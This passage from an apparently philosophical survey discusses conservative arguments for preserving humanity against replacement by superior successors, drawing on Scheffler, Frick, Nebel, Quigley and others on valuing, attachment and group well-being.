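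In their other 2016 paper, Pugh and colleagues describe a stronger form of partiality. They imagine a choice between saving humanity and saving an advanced alien civilisation that is objectively more valuable. They think one can plausibly hold that we may save humanity, "at least up to a point", just as people may sometimes put their families before the impartial good. They don't say where that point is. This permission is hard to combine with lexical inferiority if the aliens are more valuable because there are more of them, since each additional alien would have a person's claim to rescue. The two fit together better if the extra value lies in something else, such as finer art.

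Refusing to build successors should be easier to justify than letting an alien civilisation die, because the aliens already exist and the successors don't. Pugh and colleagues make a similar point in defence of bioconservatives. They accept that when we choose which beings to create, partiality can give us reason not to replace humans with superior "post-humans", even if the change would be a clear benefit from an impartial point of view. They credit Adams with anticipating the idea in his remark about a more excellent species.

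Pugh and colleagues set two main limits on the argument. Partiality weighs less than respect for persons, so if people had to change human nature to stop terrorists from killing everyone with an engineered disease, that need would outweigh the reason to preserve it. Partiality also gives little reason to resist gradual alteration, the third route to replacement. Pugh and colleagues compare humanity with a person. On one well-known theory, you can be the same person as a child whose experiences you have forgotten, because overlapping chains of memory, belief and desire connect the two of you. In the same way, humanity could change completely through many modest steps without breaking its shared history. Their argument therefore supports resistance mainly to sudden, radical transformations. To object to gradual alteration, a conservative would have to say which features humanity can't lose,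 and Hurka's two bases don't identify any.

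## Reasons for humanity to continue: Scheffler and Frick, 2007 to 2018

The philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick asked why humanity should continue, whether or not something better could replace it. Partiality towards humanity doesn't answer that question by itself, because the members of a last generation could strongly favour one another and still have no children.

### What valuing involves

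In a 2007 article on immigration and culture, Scheffler could hardly make sense of someone who valued things but didn't usually think there was any reason to keep them going. He also thought that cultures survive only by changing, so he didn't conclude that a nation should keep its culture exactly as it is.

In *The Afterlife* (2012), a set of lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler uses "valuing" to mean more than believing that something is valuable. Someone who values a village choir also worries when it runs short of tenors, thinks the worry is warranted, and treats the choir's needs as reasons to act, perhaps by giving up a free evening to rehearse. A neighbour may agree that the choir is valuable and do none of this. Scheffler sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing in his sense and wanting it to last, a claim that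 Nebel later criticised.

On this account, nearly everyone is a conservative about something, but the reasons to preserve a thing apply only to the people who value it. Cohen's particular value, by contrast, was supposed to give even the neighbour a reason to keep the choir going.

### The asteroid and the last generation

Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler predicts that most people would be deeply dismayed, even though they wouldn't be there to see it, partly because the people and things they cared about would all be destroyed. He thinks few would add up the joy and suffering the collision would prevent to decide whether it was good news on balance.

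They would probably also lose interest in much of what they were doing. Cancer research may take decades to succeed, and a cure would then help people only briefly. There would be less point in reforming institutions or having children. Cancer researchers today work cheerfully towards cures they don't expect to live to see, but the work would seem pointless to them if everyone else were going to die soon after they did.

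Because the asteroid kills people we love, Scheffler adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). Humans have become infertile and nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years, but everyone alive can live out a normal life. In the novel, most people become apathetic and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that many activities would lose their point. He doubts that people who grew up expecting to be the last generation would do any better, since they might lack confidence in what they were doing from the start.

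Scheffler's infertility scenario, taken from James's novel, is very close to the childless route to replacement, and it makes Shiller's contented last generation harder to imagine. But in the novel nobody chose to be infertile, and no successors were coming. A composer would have much less to despair about if she knew that successors would perform and argue about her music than if she knew that nobody would ever hear it again. Scheffler's cases suggest how people might react if nothing came after humanity, but they are poor evidence of how people would react if something better did.

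Scheffler concluded from his cases that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because so much else that matters to us depends on their existence. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied in the Boston Review that a condition of our valuing things needn't matter more to us than the things themselves. If it did, he argued, the Big Bang would also have to matter more to us than the things we value. Scheffler had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that although we couldn't value anything without oxygen, oxygen is only a cause of our valuing, whereas we would see the end of humanity as a reason for other things to matter less. He also held that the continuation of human life matters to us in its own right.

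Johnston also argued that a human future consisting of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or of nothing but reality shows, could demoralise us as much as having no future. If so, we need a future that contains lives with value in them. This bears on replacement because the successors in the standard case have such lives by stipulation, although Johnston was discussing human futures.

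Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that the cases give independent support to conservatism. People who think that only experiences have value could be distressed by what the last generation would go through. People who care only about consequences could object to the loss of future good. Cholbi acknowledges that Scheffler's wording is cautious. Scheffler says that our reactions highlight a conservative side to our values, not that they prove it.

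### Shiffrin's question

In "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", a commentary published with Scheffler's lectures, Seana Shiffrin asks whether we want the particular things we value to last or want there always to be someone who values things. Suppose that in three hundred years nobody plays chess, sings in a choir or reads a novel, but people have taken up other pursuits that deserve just as much devotion. We have little to regret if we mainly want valuing to continue, but a lot if we want chess, choirs and novels to last.

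Successors who cared deeply about things, and for good reasons, would preserve the practice of valuing at least as well as humans could. So if the practice is all we want to preserve, Scheffler's cases are no objection to replacement. Cholbi notes that Scheffler, in his reply to Shiffrin, seems to retreat from the claim that conservatism is fundamental to our reactions.

Most people probably want both a wider practice and their particular form of it to continue. A singer who learns that her choir will close, but that the village will have an excellent brass band, may be partly consoled and still miss the choir. Her mixed reaction is evidence that she cares about both the choir and the wider practice of making music.

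### Attachment requires acquaintance

Scheffler compared his conservatism with Cohen's in the last of the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures*. He argued that valuing a thing involves attachment to it, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that nobody can be acquainted with something that has never existed. You can't love children you haven't conceived in the way you love the children you have. You can treasure a rug that has been in your family for generations, but not one that nobody has woven yet. If you look forward to making new friends, your hopes exist but the friendships don't.

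Scheffler's account fills a gap in Cohen's argument, which appealed to loyalty and gave little reason for conservatism to anyone who felt none. According to Scheffler, anyone who values anything already favours some existing things, because attachments can't be directed at things that have never existed. This also gives him a reply to the charge of status quo bias. The objection that we would be more rational without any attachments applies to attachment in general, and doesn't show that we should be equally attached to existing and future things.

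Scheffler argues that our concern for future people comes from our attachment to things that already exist, including humanity itself. We can't be attached to the human beings of 2200, just as we can't be attached to successors we haven't built yet. But on his view, our attachment to humanity gives us more reason to want the human beings, because humanity can't continue without them.

The argument gives no reason to people who lack the attachment, such as the minister who has never visited the fishing village. Scheffler also accepts that stronger reasons can outweigh attachments, and he thinks every sane person is disposed to create things as well as conserve them.

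### Four reasons to want a human future

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about the future of humanity depend on our existing attachments rather than on a duty to promote the good. In a review of the book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves identifies four kinds of reason. The last column below is about whether successors could satisfy each one.

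| Kind of reason | Why we want humanity to continue | Could successors do as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Much of what we do has more value if others carry on after us | Largely, if they took up our projects |
| Reciprocity | Future people depend on us, and the value of our lives depends on them | Largely, for the same reason |
| Valuation | Beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and family celebrations would otherwise end | Partly, since they might sing and joke |
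| Love | We love humanity and would be distressed by its destruction | No, unless they counted as part of humanity |

Love is therefore the most important of the four reasons for anyone who objects to replacement, but it is also the target of Greaves's main criticism. She thinks Scheffler describes what we already care about without showing that we should care about it, so "Why worry about future generations?" may only give way to "Why love humanity?" Shiller could agree that people love humanity and still say they should let it be replaced.

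Scheffler could reply that love for something good doesn't need a further justification, any more than friendship does. According to Thomas Nagel in the London Review of Books, Scheffler still holds this view in his 2025 book, *One Life to Lead*. He writes there that giving special weight to the people close to us is part of valuing our relationships with them, and isn't a bias we need to excuse. Nagel is sympathetic, but wishes Scheffler had said more about the kind of impartiality that morality still requires. We would also need to know what that impartiality is before letting love of humanity decide against the successors.

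As Fanciullo (2024) points out in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Scheffler's 2018 book appeals to our attachments but also says that the value of humanity itself gives us reasons to continue the chain of generations, whatever our attachments. Frick had defended a reason of the second kind in 2017.

### Frick's two arguments

Frick contrasts what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives, which favours as many happy lives as possible, with the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity.

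Many people reject the Argument from Additional Lives because they accept the intuition of neutrality, on which adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick also discusses the philosopher John Broome's objection that this intuition makes neutrality "greedy". Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a welfare of 5, or the same child with a welfare of 6, but in the third case a neighbour loses half a unit of welfare. The third option is better than the second, because the same people exist in both and the child gains more than the neighbour loses. According to the intuition, the second option is no worse than having no child, so the third can't be worse than having no child either. But the third option combines a supposedly neutral birth with a loss to the neighbour, so the neutral birth has cancelled out the loss.

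Even if extra happy lives make the world better, that is no special reason for humanity to last a long time. In *A good exit*, Handfield compares a short history with a population the size of New York's and a much longer one with a population the size of Swindon's. In round numbers, 8 million people at a time for 1,000 years and 200,000 people at a time for 40,000 years both come to 8 billion person-years, or 100 million lives of eighty years. If all that matters is the number of happy lives, neither history is better.

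The Argument from the Final Value of Humanity doesn't depend on the number of lives. Frick compares humanity's final value to that of great works of art and natural wonders, and holds that the appropriate response to it includes being disposed to ensure that humanity survives. He attributes this value to humanity's capacities for complex language, rational thought, moral understanding, art and science, and to its sense of history. Like Scheffler, Frick links value to preservation, but his argument applies more widely, because if humanity deserves this response, even people who feel no love for it have a reason to want it to survive.

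Successors might have most of the same capacities, though, so the capacities alone don't give us a reason to prefer humanity. A conservative prefers humanity because it already exists and the successors don't.

### White rhinoceroses and jazz

The philosopher James Lenman had raised a problem for this kind of argument in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002). Humanity will die out eventually, and he saw no obvious reason, from an impersonal standpoint, why it should be later rather than sooner. It may be good that the world has white rhinoceroses, but it doesn't follow that it would be better to have more of them, or to have them for more centuries. Similarly, you can be glad that jazz exists without thinking that every extra hour of it makes the world better.

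Frick accepts that more instances needn't be better. He replies that cherishing, protecting and savouring are ways of responding to a thing's final value, and that none of them commits us to wanting more instances of it. Someone who cherishes white rhinoceroses doesn't have to want a bigger herd, but has reason to care if the last herd is dying out, because they cherish an ongoing form of life.

Lenman could answer that this addresses the number of rhinoceroses but not how long the species lasts. It is unclear why extra centuries would add value if extra animals do not. Handfield concludes that they add none in humanity's case, and sees no intrinsic value in a species lasting longer.

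A conservative can agree with Handfield about New York and Swindon and still accept Frick's conclusion. Someone choosing between the two histories before either had begun might have no reason to prefer the longer one. But people living in the last years of the crowded history belong to a humanity that already exists, which gives them a reason to preserve it that did not apply to creating it. Similarly, musicians who have inherited jazz have a reason to keep it alive, even though nobody in 1800 needed to regret its absence. Conservatives can therefore say that each generation has a reason to pass on what it has received, without claiming that a long human history is better than a short one.

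### If everyone is replaced anyway

In about 120 years, nearly everyone now alive will be dead, and other human beings will have taken their place. It is therefore hard to see what a conservative about humanity wants to conserve.

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns compares the Great Sphinx of Giza with a forest. We can respect the Sphinx without wanting another one, because the same Sphinx will still be there next year. Preserving a forest doesn't require us to plant more forests, but it does require new trees, because the old ones die.

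She uses the comparison to press Frick on what he thinks is valuable. If each human being has final value, we could respect that value without creating any more human beings, and the species would die out. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this result. If humanity as a whole is what has value, we have to create some people, but Frick must then explain what that whole is. Neither can say exactly how many trees make a forest, but this vagueness matters little while there are more than eight billion people.

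Frick's example helps explain what makes a succession of people a single continuing thing. If human generations were like those of mayflies, each would die before the next appeared, and the next would start from nothing, not knowing that anyone had lived before. The species *Homo sapiens* could last for a million years this way, but Frick says that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity'" would be lost, including our sense of history, our cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children.

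These ties answer the turnover objection better than biology does, because the deaths and births the objection is based on are how a community with such ties continues. When a grandmother teaches a child a song, the child can still sing it after she dies and can teach it to someone else. Scheffler describes traditions as practices people devise to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime. He adds that knowing people we care about will outlive us makes the future seem "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

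The mayfly case supports this answer less strongly than it may seem to. Mayfly humans would have no parents, and no science that took more than one lifetime to develop, so their lives would probably be worse than ours. A defender of the total view could regret this without caring about ties between generations. To rule out that explanation, we would have to stipulate that each generation flourished as much as we do. Even then, something worth keeping seems to be lost, although this judgment is less certain than the one about Frick's original case.

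### Whether posthumans would count as humanity

If traditions and family ties hold humanity together, successors might be able to join it. If human beings brought up the first successors, who learned the old songs, visited their human grandparents and later mourned them, those successors would have much closer ties to us than one mayfly generation has to the next. Frick doesn't settle whether humanity would survive if such successors, or greatly altered human beings, took over from us.

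Other philosophers have been more definite about what counts as humanity. Finneron-Burns reports that Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that Toby Ord would include any new moral agents we bring into existence. On either definition, the childless route would leave humanity in existence after the last human being had died.

Finneron-Burns disagrees, though she doesn't think the survival of *Homo sapiens* is enough either. She imagines a virus that permanently destroys everyone's ability to reason, a catastrophe that leaves only a man and a woman who can barely keep themselves alive, and a future in which every human life is wretched. She thinks humanity would have ended in all these cases, although some human beings would still exist. Her definition requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so uploaded minds and conscious machines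 wouldn't count, even if they could do everything we do.

It is odd to make flourishing part of the definition of survival. If people were suffering under a permanent tyranny, humanity would seem to have survived, though in misery. Frick's wording is better. He says we have reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state, and not merely to survive. The requirement of human bodies also needs a defence, as Finneron-Burns acknowledges. She appeals to Williams's idea that it matters to us that our own kind is doing these things. This again relies on partiality, which gives a reason only to human beings.

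The philosopher R. Jay Wallace suggests another way bodies may matter. He argues that the humanity we love is a species that has sustained complex cultural and personal meanings over its history. Biological limits shape nearly all the activities that have these meanings, and Wallace thinks they might lose their value for beings without the same limits. For example, a marathon would be a strange event for runners who never tired. In the standard case, the successors' lives are better than ours, so they must have worthwhile activities, but they might not be continuing ours, however carefully we had taught them.

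Handfield gives more weight to culture than to biology. He divides the welfare of a generation, *i*, into private goods, which its members produce and enjoy among themselves, and shared goods, which they gain when later generations carry on their projects. If there are *n* generations in all, then:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Suppose the present generation's private goods contribute 10 to its welfare, and having another generation to carry on its projects would add 3. Handfield says the later generation needn't belong to our species but must have some cultural continuity with ours. If aliens in a distant part of the universe happened to develop the same music and science, that would add nothing to our welfare. Successors we had brought up might add most of the 3.

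### How strong the reason is

Frick says that the reason to ensure humanity's survival can be defeated, and presumably would be if future lives weren't worth living. He doesn't say how strong it is in other cases. Fanciullo argues that nobody who adds a special value for humanity's existence to the value of people's welfare can give a plausible answer.

Fanciullo imagines a series of possible futures. In the first, every life falls just short of being worth living. In each later future, one more life is barely worth living, until all of them are. Suppose there will be 1,000 lives, each worth either +1 or −1, and humanity's existence is worth a further 100. If 460 lives are good and 540 are bad, total welfare is −80, but the further 100 raises the overall value to 20. Continuing would therefore be better than extinction, even though most people's lives wouldn't be worth living. We could avoid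 this by saying that humanity's existence has special value only when total welfare is positive, but Fanciullo thinks such a restriction would be arbitrary.

It may not be. We have reason to preserve friendships for their own sake, but much less reason to preserve one that has made both friends miserable for years. The value of a friendship seems to depend partly on how well it is going, and the same may be true of humanity. The standard case also avoids Fanciullo's problem, because continued human life in that case is worth 100 units and is well worth having. But he is right that conservatives should explain how much weight their reason has, and we can't get a number from the comparison with friendship.

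Handfield doubts that everyone shares the main reason to continue. He thinks extinction is worst for the final generations, whose projects it cuts short, so they have the strongest reasons to prevent it. Delaying extinction would benefit the people who would otherwise have been last. A later generation would then suffer the same loss, but those people would exist only because of the delay.

Handfield expects these reasons to conflict eventually with impartial ones. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun becomes a red giant in about five billion years, and any other home will become uninhabitable in time. The last people who can still live well may want children to carry on what they have made, even though those children would have wretched lives. Handfield thinks it would then be impartially better for the species to end. In the standard case, where superior successors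 would replace humanity, the impartial reason to end the species comes much earlier, while human lives are still going well, because the successors' lives would go better.

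## Which conservatism protects friendships and communities, 2021 to 2024

Cohen and Scheffler both thought we have reason to preserve valuable things, but Cohen traced the reason to the things and Scheffler to our valuing of them. In a paper that appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2022, Nebel separates the two views, finds problems in each and proposes a third:

- Existential conservatism: if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.
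- Attitudinal conservatism: if we value something that is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.
- Object-affecting conservatism: if a thing has status-value, meaning that it is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to keep it in existence if, and because, continuing to exist is good for it. This holds even when a replacement would be no less worth caring about.

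Existential conservatism is Cohen's view, except that Nebel replaces intrinsic value with final value so that the view also covers things like Princess Diana's dress.

The three kinds of conservatism differ about the friendship between Ruth and Daniel, who have played chess together for twenty years. According to existential conservatism, everyone has a reason to preserve the friendship because it is good. According to attitudinal conservatism, only people who value the friendship have a reason to preserve it. According to object-affecting conservatism, the reason to preserve the friendship is that ending it would be bad for the friendship itself.

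### Sandcastles, pleasures and a lost book

Existential conservatism seems to protect too much. A sandcastle can have final value, but nobody has reason to keep it standing for ever. One explanation is that a permanent sandcastle would be less valuable, because part of its charm is that the tide will wash it away. Nebel replies that this explanation doesn't fit Cohen's view. Someone who lets the sandcastle go because keeping it would lower its value treats it as a vessel of value, which is the mistake Cohen accused his opponents of making. Nebel also thinks we would have no reason to keep it for ever even if doing so left its value unchanged.

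Mere sensory pleasures raise a similar problem, because existential conservatism gives us a reason to keep a pleasure even when a better one is available. Nebel applies this point only to pleasures that aren't responses to something else of value. Parents delighted by a child's achievement wouldn't want to trade that delight for the greater pleasure of a good meal.

Existential conservatism also has trouble with things we have lost. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* has not survived. Nebel imagines that scholars discover a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes and could recover Aristotle's book by destroying the fake. The fake exists and may have final value, so existential conservatism gives a reason to keep it but no reason to recover the original. Nebel thinks we should be loyal to the original.

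He makes the same point about All Souls. Suppose the college takes outside money, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and the fellows can then reverse all of it. Cohen would surely want them to, but if the new institution still has some final value, his principle gives a reason to preserve it as it is and no reason to restore the old college.

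Quigley agrees that conservatives should want to restore things, but objects to the examples. The record label is probably worth less than the old college, and the fake less than Aristotle's book, so someone who cared only about total value would also restore the originals. A proper test would use a new college at least as good as the old one. Quigley thinks there would still be some reason to restore the old one, and notes that Cohen considered it a shortcoming that his own view didn't address this.

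If successors replaced humanity, existential conservatism would just as quickly give a reason to preserve them and none to bring human beings back. This is easier to accept than what it implies about All Souls, because the successors would be persons, and on almost any moral view it would be wrong to destroy them.

### Things that nobody values

Attitudinal conservatism does better with these cases. We may value a pavement drawing partly because it will fade, so valuing it needn't give us a reason to keep it for ever. If we value sensations at all, we probably value kinds of sensation rather than particular ones. Losing the capacity for sexual pleasure would be regrettable even if people became better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure, but nobody has to cling to a particular sensation. Attachments also take time to form, so the fellows of the altered All Souls might still be attached to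 the old college and not yet to the new one.

Nebel objects that attitudinal conservatism protects too little. He doesn't value opera, Slavic literature or other people's children, but thinks he has some reason to preserve them. A defender could reply that he has a reason not to harm the people who do value them. But suppose an opera lover would lose 10 units of welfare if an opera house were replaced by a theatre, then gain 11 from coming to love the theatre. She would gain overall, so concern for her welfare gives an outsider no reason to save the opera house. Nebel thinks the outsider should still save it if that is easy to do.

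Some valuable things have nobody to value them, such as a great work of art that no one has recognised. If valuing requires acquaintance, as Scheffler held, then nobody values a wilderness that no human has ever entered. Nebel thinks we have reason to preserve such places, even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones.

The acquaintance requirement is also hard to apply to the past, because people value parts of their heritage that disappeared before they were born. If they are attached only to their thoughts of those things, attitudinal conservatism no longer explains why existing things should come before future ones, since people can be just as attached to their thoughts of things they hope to create.

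These gaps matter less for humanity than for distant planets, because many people value humanity. But attitudinal conservatism gives a government or successors who don't value humanity no reason to preserve it.

### How object-affecting conservatism works

Nebel's own view relies on two kinds of value. One is status-value, which resembles what Kantians mean by saying that people have dignity, not a price. It is not a quantity, and trying to produce more of it is not the proper way to respond to it. The other is a thing's own good, meaning how well things go for it. We can increase a person's good, but each person's good is a separate quantity, and we can't combine several into the good of one larger person.

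A thing can have a good of its own and still lack status-value. Events can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but it isn't worth caring about for its own sake, so nobody has reason to want things to go well for it. Pleasure lacks status-value too. It is good for the people who feel it, and we care about it for their sake rather than its own.

Let A be an existing thing and B its possible replacement. The argument runs as follows:

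1. A has status-value, so it is worth caring about for its own sake.
2. If something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to want things to go better for it.
3. Things will go better for A if it continues than if it ends now.
4. So we have reason to preserve A.
5. B doesn't exist, and existing cannot be better for a thing than never existing.
6. So concern for B gives us no matching reason to create it, even if B would be just as worth caring about as A.

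Suppose Ruth's life will contain 80 units of welfare if she lives to old age and 40 if she dies now. Her death would make room for a newcomer whose life would contain 50. On the total view, replacing Ruth is better, because 40 + 50 = 90 is more than 80. Under object-affecting conservatism, we compare the outcomes for each individual separately. Living on is better for Ruth by 40. The newcomer exists in only one of the outcomes, so we have no other life of theirs to compare with the 50.

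Nebel argues that death can be bad for someone even if step 5 is true. When we ask whether death is bad for Ruth, he says, we compare a longer life she might have with a shorter one, rather than comparing her being alive with her never having existed. In the same way, he thinks, a friendship can go better as a whole if it lasts longer.

Many philosophers accept step 5. The usual argument is that if someone had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Nebel has criticised this argument but defends its conclusion in another way. If step 5 is false, the successors' excellent lives would give us a reason to create them for their own sake, and the asymmetry would disappear. Even if step 5 is true, someone who believes in impersonal value can say that creating successors would make the world better without being better for the successors. Nebel finds that conception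 of value deeply unattractive, but anyone who accepts it would have to weigh the impersonal reason against the reason to preserve.

Object-affecting conservatism avoids most of the earlier problems. Scrubbing off a pavement drawing too soon can be bad for the drawing, even if it wouldn't be good for the drawing to last for ever. Destroying a wilderness can be bad for the wilderness even if nobody values it or is acquainted with it. Restoration is still a problem for the view. Nebel says that we may have reason to bring an original back if that would be good for it, and also reason not to destroy its replacement. Quigley replies that this gives no distinctive reason to favour the original. If anything, the bias should favour the replacement, since the original has already suffered the harm of being destroyed.

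### Does a friendship have a good of its own?

Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems, sculptures and friendships all have a good of their own, though he doesn't insist on it. Breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, and ending the friendship is worse. But an apology can be bad for a feud in much the same sense, because it is likely to weaken or end the feud. So calling something "bad for a friendship" doesn't show that the friendship is worth caring about for its own sake, apart from the friends.

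A better test is a case that harms a friendship without harming the friends. Daniel's move abroad is such a case if he and Ruth both end up better off with their new friends. If the move is bad for the friendship, then the friendship's good must be distinct from Daniel's and Ruth's.

Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, distinguishes four ways a group's well-being might be related to its members' well-being:

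| View | What the group's well-being depends on | Has the move made anything worse for the friendship? |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive | Only its members' well-being, for example their average | No, since both friends are better off |
| Partial | Partly its members' well-being and partly something else, such as its aims | Possibly |
| Independent | Something other than its members' well-being | Possibly |
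| Eliminativist | Nothing, because groups have no well-being | No |

Object-affecting conservatism therefore protects the friendship in this case only if the partial or independent view is true of friendships. Wiland thinks different views may suit different groups, so the independent view may be right about a profit-making company while eliminativism may be right about a crowd waiting for a shop to open. He warns that an account of a nation's well-being may not apply to a particular friendship. He also quotes the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who held that groups "have no interests to be promoted beyond those of individuals".

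Something seems to be lost when Ruth and Daniel's friendship ends, but the loss may be to them rather than to the friendship itself. A long friendship can be good for a person, and losing it can be bad for her in one respect even if she gains more than she loses. To show that the friendship has its own good, we would have to find a further loss beyond everything it meant to both of them, and it is hard to say what that would be. Object-affecting conservatism is much better supported for persons than for friendships, and the friends' own attachment better explains why their friendship should continue.

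### Quigley's account of justified attachment

Quigley (2024) bases conservatism on attachment. People become attached to things through familiarity, which takes time and attention. You might become attached to a car by spending weeks rebuilding its engine, or to a house by living in it for years. But someone too absorbed in work to notice the house may never become attached to it. Breaking an attachment is painful, and Quigley counts this as a morally significant harm. So there is a reason to favour something that someone is attached to over something nobody is attached to.

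We might respond by trying to become less attached to things. Quigley's defence of attachment draws on Cohen's idea of accepting the given, which he connects with contentment. Much of the benefit comes from not comparing at all. A man who stays with his wife because he has calculated that looking for someone better would make him unhappy hasn't accepted what he has in this sense.

Quigley suggests that the bias could work like a multiplier. If you multiply the value of familiar things by 1.2, you will treat a familiar painting worth 10 as if it were worth 12. You will keep it rather than exchange it for one worth 11, but you will exchange it for one worth 13. Someone who multiplied the value of familiar things by 3 would be too conservative.

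One advantage of this account is that it explains why the wish to restore things fades. After a college changes, its members may stay attached to the old one for years while slowly becoming attached to the new one. The account also covers things of little value, such as Cohen's eraser, and explains how conservatism can go wrong. People may be attached to an unjust law, or to a suburban way of life that was acceptable when they adopted it but justice now requires them to give up. Losing these things harms them even if the change is right.

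Quigley also thinks this kind of conservatism is closer to the disposition that Cohen attributed to every sane person. In O'Brien's original version of Mirrored Histories, a valuable thing either has always existed and is then destroyed, or comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. O'Brien asks whether we should prefer the history without the destruction. Quigley grants that some people may prefer that history, but isn't sure that someone who saw no difference would seem any less sane.

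Attachment can even give people a reason to favour things that have never existed. If someone has spent years designing a dream home, it seems better to build them that house than a very different one that is slightly more valuable. Quigley accepts that the account is therefore not strictly conservative. The account is awkward for opponents of replacement, because an engineer who had spent a career designing a particular successor could have the same kind of reason to want it to exist.

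Quigley sees no conflict between this account and maximising value, since the pain of broken attachments is one of the harms to be counted. But in the standard case, the figure of 120 already allows for the losses of people now alive, including their grief, so the harm of breaking their attachments gives no additional reason to keep humanity. The only reason left in the account is the value of being people who don't constantly ask whether something better could replace what they have.

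Quigley replies to the objection about distant wildernesses and planets that concern for such things isn't part of the everyday disposition Cohen wanted to explain. Most people who have that disposition happily eat factory-farmed pigs, whose claim to status-value is much stronger than a planet's. If planets and ecosystems do matter for their own sake, we could say they have moral claims without calling this conservatism.

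The reply is reasonable for planets, but it doesn't help with something whose last admirers are dying. If the last resident of the fishing village stays attached to it until she dies, the village lasts as long as her attachment, and nobody is left to suffer when the village ends.

### What each account protects

Neither Nebel nor Quigley applies these accounts to the replacement of humanity, so this report does so in the table below. The table assumes that the people, friendships and communities are worth having, and that the last generation in the childless route is content. Each cell shows whether the account gives some reason against the loss, even if that reason isn't strong enough to decide the matter.

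| What might be lost | Route | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Killing | Yes | For those who value the person | Yes | If attached people survive to grieve |
| Friendship | Killing | Yes | For those who value it | Only if it has its own good | If attached people survive to grieve |
| Community | Killing | Yes | For those who value it | Only if it has its own good | If attached people survive to grieve |
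| Humanity | Killing | Yes, if it has final value | For those who value it | Only if it has its own good | Not if everyone dies at once |
| Person | Childless | No life cut short | No life cut short | No life cut short | No life cut short |
| Friendship | Childless | None cut short | None cut short | None cut short | None cut short |
| Community | Childless | Yes | For those who value it | Only if it has its own good | Only if the last members would grieve |
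| Humanity | Childless | Yes, if it has final value | For those who value it | Only if it has its own good | Only if the last generation would grieve |

Reasons to preserve friendships and communities add little to the case against killing people, because killing is already terrible for the victims. The attachment account looks weakest if everyone dies at once and without pain, since nobody would be left to grieve. The reason against killing in that case has to be something other than broken attachments, but this doesn't commit Quigley to thinking the killing permissible.

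The childless route need not shorten any life. Friendships can last until one of the friends dies, as they could if people kept having children. Conservatives may have reasons to help the last humans live longer, but they would have the same reasons if humanity continued.

Object-affecting conservatives also cannot appeal to the human children the last generation never has, because Step 5 of Nebel's argument rules out creating those children for their own sake, just as it rules out creating successors for theirs.

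Communities are different because they can end without anything being taken from their members. Suppose All Souls stopped electing new fellows. The present fellows could keep their rooms and friends for life, but in sixty or seventy years there would be no college. Anyone who thinks this would be a loss, even if all the fellows were content, must think the college is worth preserving in its own right. An objection to the childless route likewise depends on whether communities or humanity can be worth preserving in their own right.

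### Whether communities and humanity can lose anything

Takahashi (2026) argues in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* that organised groups, such as companies and states, can have well-being. Suppose a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Its employees and shareholders gain, but the company loses assets, which seems bad for it. Companies also have aims, which may differ from their members' aims. If a person's life goes better when her desires are satisfied, the same may be true of a group that has desires.

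Many philosophers reject this because they think only conscious beings can have well-being. Takahashi proposes the weaker requirement that a thing must either be capable of consciousness or have a part that has well-being. A chair meets neither condition, but a company with human members meets the second.

Takahashi takes no position on groups that have no way of making decisions, so the argument is more promising for the fishing village, if it has a council, than for most friendships. The village may have aims, such as keeping the lifeboat crewed, that the childless route would defeat. Nebel thinks it may be bad for a conversation to stop before it achieves its aim, but not once it has reached its proper conclusion. The village's disappearance could also be premature in this sense, because a lifeboat crew's work is never finished.

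But if a village's good depends on its aims, that good can change when the aims do. A council that sincerely decided to let the village die out would satisfy its aim by doing so. The last generation's communities might all make that decision, and this argument would then give no reason to preserve them.

A community's good might also be part of its members' good. Wiland imagines two runners on opposing teams who finish with the same time and equally want the same team to win. He finds it plausible that the runner on the winning team benefits more, just because her team does well. He thinks groups and their members are most likely to affect each other's well-being this way in families, unions and religious bodies, which look after members who identify with them. If so, the decline of a village could be bad for its last residents even if they didn't mind it. But that would be another loss to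 people now alive, and the standard case already includes such losses.

It is harder to show that humanity has a good of its own. The environmental philosopher Lawrence Johnson argued that *Homo sapiens* is a living individual with interests distinct from those of its members. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, accept that a species may be an individual thing whose parts are organisms. But a Styrofoam cup is also an individual thing, and it has no interests. A species is also much less unified than an organism. If a species has interests, they think the most plausible ones are in lasting, having a large population and adapting, none of which requires its members to live well.

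Sandler and Crane add that having interests isn't enough to make something matter morally. An oak tree may have interests that no one has to be concerned about. If being a living species were enough, every species would matter equally, including wolves and *E. coli*. The childless route might then be bad for *Homo sapiens*, but the reason to prevent it would be no stronger than the reason to save a species of bacterium.

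*The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* makes a more moderate proposal, that a species' group well-being is the common good of its members. This may include survival, reproduction and social organisation insofar as they support the members' welfare. But if the last human generation lives well without reproducing, it is hard to see how its common good is diminished.

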